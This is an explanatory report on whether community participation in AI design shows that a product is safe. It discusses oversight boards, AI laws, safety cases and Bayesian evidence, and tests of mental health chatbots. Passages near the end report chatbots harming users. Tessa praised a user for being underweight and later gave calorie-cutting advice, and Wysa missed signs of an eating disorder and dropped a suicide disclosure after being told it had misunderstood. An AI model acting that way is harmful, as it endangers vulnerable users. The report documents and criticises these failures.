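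But people can work closely with a developer and stay independent. Axon's board cooperated with the company for years and even drafted safeguards for a pilot that a majority of the board voted against. Nine members resigned when Axon went further. They had outside staff and careers that did not depend on Axon, which a teenager on the chatbot panel might not have. Professional evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to see things the company's way.

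The table applies the four parts of oversight to the four main arrangements. Only Te Hiku Media puts the affected community in charge.

| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Standard | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's council | Outsiders whom the company chose | Company briefings | None agreed in advance | Advice |
| Axon's ethics board | Outsiders with outside staff | Products in development | A duty to consult the board, but no binding test for products | Advice, publication, resignation |
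| Research ethics boards | Partial, with at least one outside member | Study plans and reports of problems | Federal criteria for approval | Can refuse, change or suspend a study |
| Te Hiku Media | None, because the community owns the developer | Full | The community's own | Full control |

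## What laws and standards require

Few companies will give outsiders a say over a launch unless a law makes them. Five official instruments deal with consulting people about decisions that affect them, four of them written for AI:

- the European Union's AI Act
- the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- M-25-21, a memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB)
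- HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, from the Council of Europe
- the United Nations disability convention

None of the five laws and standards in the table accepts participation as proof that a product is safe. The convention treats it as a right, and the other four treat it as a way to gather information for an assessment that a company or public body makes itself. The table is current as of December 2026.

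| Instrument | Who consults | Whom | When | What must happen to the answers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Nobody has to, though organisations assessing a high-risk system may | Representatives of affected groups, experts, civil society | Before first use | Nothing specified | A national regulator receives the assessment |
| NIST framework | Any organisation that adopts it | Users, outside experts, affected communities | Throughout | Take them into account in assessments | Nobody |
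| M-25-21 | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | End users and the public, where appropriate | Design, development and use | Use them to inform decisions | A reviewer inside the agency, and OMB |
| HUDERIA | Any organisation that chooses to | People the system may affect, especially those most at risk | Usually after a first risk analysis | Feed them into the assessment | Nobody outside |
| UN convention, Article 4(3) | Governments that have joined | Disabled people, including children, through their own organisations | While making and carrying out laws, policies and other decisions | Consider them and explain the outcome, according to the UN committee | The UN committee |

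### The European Union

The European Commission's *Article 27* sets out the AI Act's rule on fundamental rights impact assessments, which certain organisations must complete before first using a high-risk AI system. The rule covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, and what they will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain. The rule does not require them to consult the people affected.

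Consultation is mentioned only in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duties of its own. The European Commission's *Recital 96* says organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups, where appropriate, "to collect relevant information". The organisation then sends its completed form to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products.

An earlier draft of the Act went much further. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) records the amendments that members adopted in June 2023, and a legal opinion by AWO (2023) reproduces the relevant one. It would have required all but small and medium-sized organisations to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible and to give the bodies they consulted six weeks to respond. An organisation that could not produce a detailed plan for reducing the risks would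 have been barred from using the system. Article 27 contains neither the consultation duty nor this ban. But even under the draft, the organisation would have written its own assessment and decided whether its plan was good enough.

Article 27 was due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027. The rules will not cover systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The same amendments let organisations reuse parts of the data protection impact assessments they already carry out under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law.

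The GDPR requires an organisation carrying out a data protection impact assessment to seek the views of the people whose data it handles, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". AWO points out that the law never defines this phrase and argues that the duty therefore lacks "any practically enforceable meaning". Organisations also don't have to publish these assessments.

This duty is weak, but it may be the only one of these European duties that applies to the companion chatbot. A chatbot sold to families is not obviously a high-risk system under the AI Act, and its maker does not provide a public service. But the company would store children's private conversations, so it would probably need a data protection impact assessment. It would then have to ask teenagers or their representatives for their views, or be ready to argue that asking was not appropriate.

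### American agencies and voluntary frameworks

M-25-21 creates a firmer duty, but only for federal agencies. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must give end users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate, and must use that feedback to inform their decisions. They must stop any use of such AI that does not meet the memorandum's minimum requirements.

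Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs used AI to estimate which patients were at risk of suicide. OMB presumes that using AI to assess patients' risk is high-impact. The department could hold public hearings, watch veterans use the system, or hand out a "Tell Us About Your Experience" sheet, all of which the memorandum recommends. Comments on the sheet might show that the system confuses people, but the sheet would be a poor way to learn that some veterans now avoid the clinic because of the system.

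The memorandum relies on other evidence of safety. Agencies must test a system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, then keep monitoring it. A reviewer who works for the agency but did not help develop the system examines the impact assessment and passes any concerns to the official who must sign to accept the risk. Veterans' feedback may influence the official, but nobody has to obtain their agreement.

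Small, short pilots are exempt from these requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement, including the one on feedback, after finding that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency normally publishes a summary. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually, even if it relies on an off-the-shelf commercial product. OMB can see from this where agencies use such systems, but a list of uses does not show whether anyone listened to the people affected.

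The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, and the Federation of American Scientists describes the new approach as more flexible and driven more by the agencies. The old memorandum directed agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, when AI affected people's rights. The new one calls for an option to give feedback, which people have to find and use on their own, and the people a system has harmed most may be the least likely to do so.

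The NIST framework advises organisations to consult affected communities in support of assessments, as far as their own risk tolerance makes this necessary, and to give those communities ways to report problems and appeal against a system's decisions. An organisation that tolerates a lot of risk can therefore decide that it needs little consultation. The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary and non-binding, so no regulator enforces this advice. According to the web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a revision is in progress, and the White House has told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. It is unclear whether the revision will keep the passages on affected communities.

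The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) gives the most detailed advice on how to consult. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and its method is also voluntary. HUDERIA advises teams to look for people who face disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable to harm, or have little power over how the system is designed and used. It also advises team members to consider how their own background limits what they notice. Teams then set objectives, choose a method and carry out the consultation.

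However, a team can skip all of this, because the method leaves the decision to the authorities or the project team. HUDERIA also normally starts with a risk analysis in which the team initially decides whether to build or deploy the system. If the team concludes that the likely effects are insignificant, it can end the assessment there. The chatbot company might decide in good faith that dependence was a minor risk, and so never consult the former users who could have told it otherwise.

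### The disability convention

Article 4(3) of the disability convention is the most demanding of the five on who must be consulted. It requires governments to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, expressly including children, through their representative organisations. This duty applies when governments develop and carry out laws and policies under the convention, and when they make other decisions on issues that concern disabled people.

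This partly solves the problem of representation, because the government cannot simply pick a few agreeable individuals. In guidance issued in 2018, the convention's UN committee distinguished organisations led by disabled people from those that only provide services to them or speak on their behalf. It also told authorities to inform the organisations of the outcome and explain how the organisations' views had been considered. None of the four AI instruments contains a comparable duty to reply to the people consulted.

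But Article 4(3) binds governments, not companies. A ministry drawing up rules for companion chatbots in schools would have to involve organisations of autistic people, but the convention would not require the same of the company selling the chatbot. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, so the duty does not bind the American government. The EU has joined in its own right.

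The committee reviews governments' reports and can consider complaints against countries that have accepted its complaints procedure, but it cannot force a government to change course. It also does not test products, so a government could comply fully with Article 4(3) and still approve an unsafe chatbot.

### Laws for the largest developers

Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that large developers in New York will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California also requires published frameworks, but allows 15 days for incident reports. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which *Illinois Raises the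 Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes as the first such requirement in any state.

None of these duties involves consulting the people a model might harm. California comes closest to giving the public a role. The state must provide a way for both developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents, but reporting one gives a person no part in deciding what the developer does next.

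Leaving communities out is easier to defend here than it would be for a companion chatbot, because these laws are mainly about catastrophes. California defines a catastrophe, roughly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Specialists have to judge dangers like these, and a panel of ordinary users would add little. A teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot is not a catastrophe in this sense, so the duties don't cover it. The chatbot company would probably also be too small for the laws to cover, though its model supplier might not be.

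The state laws produce incident reports and independent audits, which provide evidence about a product's safety that a consultation cannot. A parent would learn more from either one than from a list of workshops, if it covered the harm she was worried about and she was allowed to see it.

### Whether consultation should be compulsory

Campaigners in Europe want organisations to be required to involve affected people in assessments under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act. Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, argue that without outside input the assessment is only a self-assessment, which could encourage a "tick box culture". They want organisations to address participants' concerns, explain their decisions, and always remain free to refuse to deploy a system. CECU (2025), the Spanish consumer federation that published their report,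 wants affected groups to be able to halt deployment themselves. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, considers its members particularly well placed to advise on the assessments.

Russo Botero and Scott support their case with RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Its scores help guide decisions on parole and temporary release, yet prisoners received no information about the assessment or its consequences. Outside researchers later found that the system tended to overestimate risk and that it treated prisoners more harshly if they had mental health or addiction problems or were in severe poverty.

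The case shows why secrecy is dangerous, but it only partly supports compulsory consultation. Prisoners could have said that nobody had explained the scores, and might have challenged false information in their files. But they could hardly have discovered from their own cases that the system overestimated risk across the prison population. Researchers found that by analysing data on many prisoners, so the case supports independent audits at least as strongly.

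The main objection to compulsory consultation is that it would become a formality. A regulator can easily check that a meeting took place, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. The Detroit process that Pandey and Saxena studied left full records but changed nothing, and Axon announced its school drones despite a duty to consult its ethics board. A legal duty could even make matters worse, because a company could hold one perfunctory meeting and then tell parents that it had met its obligations to the autistic community.

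Recruiting people fairly, paying them and waiting six weeks for answers might be a much heavier burden for a charity than for a large bank. This is presumably why Parliament's draft exempted smaller organisations, although a small company can harm its customers as badly as a large one.

Defenders of a duty can reply that the formality objection applies mainly to laws that require only consultation. A law could also require the organisation to publish each serious objection with a reasoned answer, and let a regulator send back an assessment that ignored one. Such a law would add some of the justification, judgement and consequences that Bovens found missing from consultation. The chatbot company could still give polite reasons for rejecting every objection. But if autistic teenagers had warned about dependence and the company had dismissed them, parents and the regulator would have the warning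 in writing, and so would a court if the harm later occurred.

A duty to consult seems better than the present wording, "where appropriate", as long as the law also requires tests and gives someone independent the power to act on the results. Without those, compulsory consultation would mostly produce more records of participation.

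## How much participation counts as evidence of safety

A parent may still learn something about the chatbot from a record of participation. Suppose the first four premises hold: autistic teenagers had a real role, recognised serious harms, spoke for others like them and persuaded the company to make changes. The fifth premise is that the changes worked and the product on sale is still the one the teenagers examined. To establish this, the company has to show what the chatbot does now, not just describe its workshops.

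### Participation inside a safety case

Engineers who have to convince outsiders that a reactor or an aircraft system is safe often write a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It also reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

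*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The chatbot company might claim that its product reliably offers a crisis line when an autistic teenager mentions suicide, even after hours of conversation. As evidence, it might report that the chatbot did so in 990 of 1,000 simulated conversations. It would also need an argument that the simulated conversations resemble real ones, because otherwise the result would reveal little about how the chatbot responds to customers.

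Participation can strengthen that argument. Autistic teenagers might point out that few of them would type "I want to kill myself" and suggest the indirect messages they would type instead. If the company used those messages in its simulations, much as DisaBench used realistic questions from disabled contributors, the test would be a better guide to real conversations. Someone would still have to run the test, because the teenagers could not know from writing the messages whether the chatbot would offer the crisis line in 990 of the new conversations or only 600.

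For older kinds of software, safety engineers worked out when to rely on testing and when to rely on the development process. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) explains that testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates between one per 1,000 and one per 10,000 hours. The target for the most critical software in civil aircraft is one failure per billion flying hours, which would take about 114,000 years of testing to confirm. Many standards therefore require developers to follow a prescribed process instead.

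Habli and colleagues find a "large inductive gap" in this approach, because developers can follow a good process and still build something that fails. They cite the safety engineer John McDermid, who concluded that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not consider his assessment conclusive. In their own approach, the main argument rests on evidence about the product. Evidence about the process is used to show why the product evidence should be trusted, for example whether the testers were competent and independent of the designers, and whether their tests covered every safety requirement. Participation belongs with the process evidence, as a reason to trust a test. *Safe AI* (2022) similarly distinguishes evidence that the actual system is safe from evidence that its developers followed good practice.

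Feakins and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of relying only on tests of the finished product, which they think recent safety cases for AI tend to do. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the danger, rather than because they didn't crash in tests. By this reasoning, an early decision not to train the chatbot on whatever keeps users talking is evidence of safety, and teenagers who prompted that decision deserve some of the credit. A good safety case would describe the decision and its measured effect on dependence, and would gain little from a list of who attended the meeting.

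Affected people also have a part in deciding how much risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues say that relevant and affected stakeholders, such as regulators, users and developers, need to decide how much remaining risk they will tolerate. A test can show that one long conversation in 100 ends without the crisis line, but not whether that is good enough for a product that teenagers could do without. Teenagers and their families have a better claim to answer that question than the test engineers.

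Developers write their own safety cases, and critics say these give a false sense of assurance because an adequate one is very difficult to write or review. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise in approving what the developer already wanted to do. A company could add the names of its community advisers to such a document without making it more reliable.

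### How far a claim should raise confidence

Parents rarely see a safety case, so they have to judge the chatbot by what the company chooses to tell them. A fact about a company is useful evidence if it is true of the makers of safe products much more often than of the makers of unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio measures this difference, and Bayes' rule uses it to update the odds that a product is safe:

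odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (share of safe products with the evidence ÷ share of unsafe products with it)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a parent thinks a chatbot is as likely to be safe as unsafe, or odds of 1 to 1. The company then says it has community advisers. If 80% of safe products and 70% of unsafe ones have such advisers, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.14. The odds that the chatbot is safe become 1.14 to 1, and the probability rises from 50% to 1.14 ÷ 2.14, or about 53%.

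Now suppose the company gives participants a veto over the launch and publishes every objection they made and how it resolved each one. If 40% of safe products and 5% of unsafe ones have such a record, the ratio is 8 and the probability rises to 8 ÷ 9, or 89%. The table also shows the result for a more sceptical parent, who starts by giving the chatbot a 10% chance of being safe.

| What the company can show | Safe products with it | Unsafe products with it | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% | Confidence, starting from 10% |
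|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community advisers | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 53% | 11% |
| A veto, and every objection published with its resolution | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% | 47% |

Evidence of safety is strong when the maker of an unsafe product would find it hard to produce. Advisers are weak evidence in this example because almost any company can recruit some. The veto and the published objections would be much harder for the maker of a dangerous chatbot to produce, because it would have to persuade the participants not to block the launch, and then either publish their warnings or hope that none of them noticed the omission. Expense alone does not make evidence strong, since a careless but wealthy company can hold a lavish workshop.

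A company without such a record is not necessarily hiding something. In the example, 60% of safe products and 95% of unsafe products lack one, so finding no record lowers a parent's confidence that a product is safe only from 50% to 39%.

Companies often offer several reassurances at once, and parents can easily double-count them. Suppose that advisers, workshops and a well-known advocate's endorsement each had a likelihood ratio of 1.14. If they were independent, together they would raise the probability that the product is safe from 50% to 60%. But a company with advisers can usually arrange a workshop as well, so the workshop adds less evidence than the advisers do. Unless the company publishes every objection, it also chooses what to mention. If it held five workshops and describes only the one that went well, parents should give that description less weight.

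A strong signal can also weaken once people start to rely on it. If parents began to favour products with published objections, more makers of unsafe products would try to produce similar records. If the share of these makers with such a record rose from 5% to 30%, the record would justify only 57% confidence that a product is safe.

The ratio does not show why safe products have the record more often. Participants with a veto may have made those products safer, or companies whose products were already safe may have been more willing to offer a veto. A parent choosing a chatbot can rely on the record in either case. The difference is crucial for a legislator considering compulsory vetoes, because a veto offered only under compulsion is not evidence that the company is confident in its product's safety. The benefit would then have to come entirely from what the participants did with their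 power. Trials that compare projects with and without participation can measure that better.

### What a clean result from testers leaves open

The company might make a more specific claim, such as "100 autistic teenagers tested the chatbot and none of them came to serious harm". This is outcome evidence, but it still leaves room for a lot of harm. If the chatbot seriously harms a proportion *p* of its users, the chance that it harms none of 100 testers is:

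(1 − *p*)^100

If a chatbot seriously harms 3% of its users, the chance that it harms none of 100 testers is 0.97^100, or about 5%. At the usual standard of 95% confidence, 3% is therefore about the highest harm rate the company could not rule out if none of the 100 is harmed. Among a million users, that rate would mean 30,000 people seriously harmed. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three: after *n* trials without a failure, the true rate may still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. The shortcut is too rough for very small groups, but the full formula shows that if none of 12 testers is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 22%.

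If a serious harm is rarer, affecting one user in 1,000, a group of 100 testers has about a 10% chance of including anyone affected. To have a 90% chance of seeing at least one case, the company would need about 2,300 testers (0.999^2,300 ≈ 0.1). Rates this low still matter for popular products. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in an October 2025 post that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people" (quoted in Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*).

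These calculations depend on several assumptions:

- The testers are a random sample of the people who will use the product.
- They use it for as long, and in the same ways, as those people will.
- Harm to one tester does not make harm to another more or less likely.
- Somebody notices and reports every serious harm.
- The product stays the same after the test.

Real tests usually don't meet these assumptions, which makes a clean result less reassuring. If testers notice and report only half of the serious harms, the company needs about 4,600 testers instead of 2,300. Adding testers also won't reveal dependence if the sessions are too short for it to develop.

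The calculation applies to testers who use a product normally. Red-teamers may find a fault in an afternoon that ordinary users would meet once in 10,000 conversations, and one such discovery can be more informative than 100 uneventful trials. But when red-teamers find nothing, no comparably simple formula can estimate how safe the product is, because the result depends on their skill and what they tried.

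### Mental health apps with clinical credentials

Companies that sell mental health apps similarly say that clinicians helped design their products, and offer this as a reason to trust the apps. Tests of these apps show how such a claim can compare with a product's behaviour, though they do not measure what community participation achieves.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, worked with a Stanford psychiatry laboratory to test five apps for its report *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026). Between January and April 2026, researchers posing as children and teenagers exchanged more than 3,100 messages with the apps. The conversations covered 13 conditions, including eating disorders, psychosis and suicidal thoughts, and in some of them the fictional teenager revealed the problem only gradually. Psychiatrists then judged the transcripts against clinical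 standards.

Common Sense Media gave full ratings to three of the products. It rated the risk to young people as minimal for Sonar, low for Alongside and unacceptable for the consumer version of Wysa. Schools provide Sonar and Alongside to their pupils, whereas anyone aged 13 or over can download Wysa and use it. Wysa reports more than 6 million users. It also has a version for schools and health services that includes human oversight, but the tests did not cover that version.

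Wysa had the most impressive research record of the three. Its makers had published dozens of peer-reviewed papers, and American regulators had given it a designation reserved for promising medical devices. But most of the research concerned adults, many with chronic illnesses. In one conversation, a tester posing as a teenager described vomiting to feel better and red marks on the knuckles, a recognised sign of self-induced vomiting. Wysa offered breathing exercises and asked how the tester felt about these changes. It started its crisis procedure only when the tester named a laxative. If a user mentioned suicide and then chose the option "You misunderstood", Wysa accepted the correction and moved on.

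The school products did better mainly because people were ready to step in. Staff at Sonar send every message themselves, with an AI model suggesting replies. Alongside uses a chatbot but alerts the school when a pupil seems to be in danger. When the researchers simulated crises, a person called the imaginary pupil's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. Common Sense Media stresses that the AI in these products also missed warning signs, but somebody could catch its mistakes.

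Clinicians write all the instructions for Alongside's chatbot, yet the system labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a school counsellor looking at the dashboard might have overlooked it. The company says the system now immediately alerts the school to statements about purging and other dangerous attempts to lose weight. Common Sense Media had not confirmed this change when it published its results.

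Common Sense Media concludes that "clinical framing does not equal clinical safety." A claim of clinical input does little to separate safe apps from unsafe ones if nearly all of them make it. If a tester simulates a crisis and gets a phone call from the company within 15 minutes, that is much better evidence, because a company that employs nobody to make such calls could not do this.

The same results do not show whether community participation works. Both school products also involve young people in their development, Alongside through interns and advisers and Sonar through a youth advisory board, and both received good ratings. But they differ from Wysa in many other ways, including the staff on call, so the young people's involvement may not explain the ratings. The tests also did not follow real teenagers over time, and three products are far too few to estimate how often clinical input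 goes with safety. Common Sense Media gets some of its funding from technology companies, including makers of products it evaluates, though it says they have no say in its tests or ratings.

The other two apps disappeared before Common Sense Media could publish full ratings. Earkick left Apple's App Store during the tests in April 2026. Youper left both major app stores later that month, shortly after Common Sense Media had sent all five companies its preliminary findings. The two had reported more than 3 million users between them, and neither gave those users notice, an explanation or a referral to other help. An assurance about how a company built its product does not help people who rely on the product when it disappears.

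Joe Braidwood, a technology executive, started the AI therapy service Yara AI with a clinical psychologist. According to Lazzaro, he also recruited someone from AI safety, set up an advisory board of mental health professionals, and added filters and automated monitoring. He and his co-founder shut the service down in November 2025 because he had concluded that AI was useful for everyday stress but dangerous for someone in crisis, and that it was hard to tell the two kinds of user apart.

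Braidwood said that nothing alarming had ever happened with Yara, but the service had only a few thousand users. If it had 2,000, and he would have heard about every serious case, the rule of three still allows for a harm rate of up to 0.15%, or 1,500 people in a million. The closure does not prove that Yara was dangerous either. The company had run out of money in July, and a new Illinois law against AI therapy had made it harder to raise more. Braidwood has since started a business concerned with transparency in AI safety, so he has an interest in how people understand the story. Still, he knew exactly how much professional advice Yara had received, and he did not consider it enough.

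### A chatbot that changed after its tests

The best-known failure of the fifth premise happened in 2022 and 2023. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had paid researchers to develop Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. The original Tessa could give only replies its designers had written in advance. One designer, the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, said they had chosen this design because they did not think AI was ready for people at risk of an eating disorder.

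*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a thorough six-month review of up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users of the chatbot, Tessa. The reviewers were mental health professionals and psychology students, so this was professional involvement, and the users served mainly as a source of data. In one of the alarming exchanges they found, Tessa asked when the user had felt best about their body. The user answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones", and Tessa replied with praise. The team replaced many of Tessa's automatic compliments with neutral wording. After making many such changes, they reviewed 26,305 lines of comments and found only a few minor errors.

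Chan and colleagues had slightly more than the 2,300 users needed for a good chance of seeing a harm that affects one user in 1,000. However, some users may have sent only one message, and the reviewers looked for bad replies rather than following up on what happened to people. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, by the makers of a later chatbot, also says that Tessa proved effective in a randomised trial. This was strong evidence about the original version of Tessa by the standards of mental health chatbots.

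NEDA made Tessa available on its website in February 2022. Later that year, according to NEDA's account in Futurism, Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added generative AI to all its products. Tessa could then compose replies that nobody had written or checked. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), NEDA says that nobody told it about the change and that it would not have given approval. Cass says that its contract with NEDA covered the change.

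In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took it down less than 24 hours after she sent in screenshots. Maxwell said the advice "might sound benign to the general listener" but could feed an eating disorder. She also works as a consultant in the field, so her personal and professional knowledge can't be separated. But in one conversation she found a problem that the earlier review could not have found, because it had examined a different product.

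The update may not explain everything that went wrong. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders charity had complained that Tessa was telling her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Cass says that advice came from the prewritten replies, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Cass also says that NEDA reported a bad answer from the new AI feature early in 2023, but NEDA's chief executive told Michigan Public that she did not know which incident Cass meant. A dated list of changes, available to both sides, would have settled much of this dispute.

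Lee and colleagues list model updates by outside suppliers among the features of AI products that traditional safety cases cannot handle on their own. Feakins and colleagues treat a safety case as a document that developers must keep up to date until they retire the system. Developers also need to keep claims about participation up to date until then.

### A record that outsiders could check

The claim "Autistic people helped to design it" is hard to disprove, which makes it weak evidence. It would be much more useful if the company published details that others could check. Mushkani, who compiled the atlas of 131 projects, proposes that interpreting any such claim requires at least four details: the stage at which people took part, who they were, which decisions they influenced, and the mechanism that turned their input into decisions. He classes a record as "documentation-insufficient"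 if it claims participation but omits the stage, the mechanism or the influence on decisions.

Mushkani presents the four items as a minimum for documentation, not as proof of quality. A company could supply all four for a process that missed every serious harm. To support a claim about safety, the record also has to connect what participants said to what the product does, so the table adds five items to his four. The entries for the chatbot are invented.

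| Item | What the company might publish |
|---|---|
| Stage (Mushkani) | Early design, and testing from March to August; nobody took part in training the model |
| Participants (Mushkani) | Nine members of an autistic-led youth organisation, aged 14 to 17, and five former users |
| Decisions influenced (Mushkani) | Time limits, the crisis message and the launch date, but not the choice of model |
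| Mechanism (Mushkani) | A majority could block the launch; the company had to answer other objections in writing within 30 days |
| Selection and ties | The youth organisation chose its own members; the company paid everyone by the hour and let them speak publicly |
| Exposure | At least four months of ordinary use, plus access to a summary of incident reports |
| Objections | 31 in total, of which the company accepted 22 and rejected nine, with reasons; two asked it not to launch at all |
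| Tests of the changes | Results before and after each accepted change, including failures |
| Version | The model and settings that participants examined, and a dated list of changes since then |

Each entry gives outsiders something to check. A journalist could ask the youth organisation whether it chose the participants. A parent could see that nobody under 14 took part and that four months might be too short to reveal some kinds of dependence. A school could ask an independent evaluator to repeat the tests. Leaving out an embarrassing objection would also be risky for the company, because the teenager who raised it would be free to reveal the omission.

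Much of this information could go in a hazard log, which engineers already use to keep track of the dangers in a system and what the developer has done about each one. If a teenager warned that the chatbot discouraged users from seeing their friends, the company could enter the warning as a hazard, assign someone to deal with it, and record the change they made and the test that showed whether it worked. If the company accepted the remaining risk, it would record who made that decision.

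Publishing everything could harm the participants, especially teenagers who have told few people that they are autistic. Mushkani's atlas lists participants as organisations or groups rather than individuals, and people can ask him to remove or restrict sensitive details. The atlas also keeps critical comments separate from corrections, so editing an entry does not erase a disagreement. The chatbot company could follow the same rules. If it keeps some details confidential, an independent evaluator could inspect them and publish a finding.

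The version entry needs the most upkeep. Whenever the company or its supplier changes the model, the company should rerun the tests participants helped write and, if the chatbot's behaviour has changed noticeably, ask the participants to try it again. Until it has done so, it should mark the record as applying to an earlier product.

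## What studies have measured about the effects of participation

The five premises would matter less if studies had shown directly that products made with participation harm fewer people. A parent could then give the chatbot company some credit for involving autistic people without knowing exactly how they had helped, much as patients take a drug that has passed its trials without knowing how it works. Most controlled trials of participation come from health care.

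*Consumer engagement in health care policy, research and services* (Wiles, Kay and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 randomised trials with 136,265 participants. Nearly all of the trials compared work done by professionals alone with work that patients, carers or other members of the public had helped to shape or carry out.

Four of the trials, in Nepal, Bangladesh and Vietnam, counted deaths. Researchers chose at random which communities would have local groups working on the health of mothers and babies. Across 83,925 births, 1,028 newborn babies died in the communities with groups and 1,282 in the others. After allowing for the number of births on each side, the risk of a newborn dying was 16% lower with the groups. Deaths among mothers did not fall. There were 80 in the communities with groups and 78 in the others.

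### What the mothers' groups did

Fewer deaths among babies is about as strong as outcome evidence gets, but most of these groups did something quite different from advising a developer. In Nepal, according to *Sustainability of community-based women's groups*, paid local women who were not health workers led the groups through 24 monthly meetings, using a manual and picture cards. Members identified problems facing mothers and babies, chose ways to tackle them, carried these out with their neighbours, and judged how well they had worked. *Effects of women's groups practising participatory learning and action* (Seward, Neuman and colleagues, 2017) reports that groups in Malawi organised bicycle ambulances, mobile clinics and shared funds.

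Seward and colleagues combined data from seven trials of women's groups. At home births in areas with groups, birth attendants were more likely to wash their hands and to cut the cord with a sterile blade, and the odds that they used a clean delivery kit nearly tripled. But the team found no clear evidence that more women went for antenatal care or gave birth in a clinic. The groups therefore seem to have worked mostly by changing what families and birth attendants did at home.

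This would explain why attendance mattered. In the first Bangladeshi trial, only 3% of women went to a group, and newborn deaths did not clearly fall. Researchers then set up many more groups in the same districts, and deaths fell by 38%. A company's panel of a dozen teenagers cannot work this way, because almost none of the chatbot's users would attend it. A closer equivalent would be groups of autistic teenagers in every town, meeting monthly to agree on limits for their own use and to look out for friends who were withdrawing. Such groups might well protect them even if the company changed nothing.

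*Effect of facilitation of local maternal-and-newborn stakeholder groups on neonatal mortality* (Persson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) reports the Vietnamese trial, in which the groups consisted of health staff and local politicians, and laywomen led the meetings. Over three years the groups made no clear difference to newborn deaths, but in the third year the odds of death were about half those in the comparison areas. The researchers had expected a delayed effect but had not said in advance how long the delay would be, which makes the third-year result less convincing.

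The table gives the results of all eight trials. A ratio below 1 means fewer newborn deaths in areas with groups. The range is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Trial | Ratio of newborn deaths | Range | Among the four that Wiles and colleagues pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Nepal, 2001–2003 | 0.70 | 0.53–0.94 | Yes |
| Rural Bangladesh, 2005–2007 | 0.92 | 0.75–1.12 | Yes |
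| Rural Bangladesh, 2009–2011 | 0.62 | 0.43–0.89 | Yes |
| Quang Ninh, Vietnam, 2008–2011 | 0.96 | 0.73–1.25 | Yes |
| Rural eastern India, 2005–2008 | 0.68 | 0.59–0.78 | No |
| Rural eastern India, 2009–2012 | 0.69 | 0.53–0.89 | No |
| Rural Malawi, 2005–2009 | 0.59 | 0.40–0.86 | No |
| Mumbai, India, 2006–2009 | 1.48 | 1.06–2.08 | No |

Five of the eight trials found clear reductions in newborn deaths, so the benefit in poor rural areas is hard to dismiss. But in Mumbai, more newborns died in the areas with groups. The method may therefore save lives in one place and not in another, even when the organisers follow much the same steps.

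### Patients as advisers

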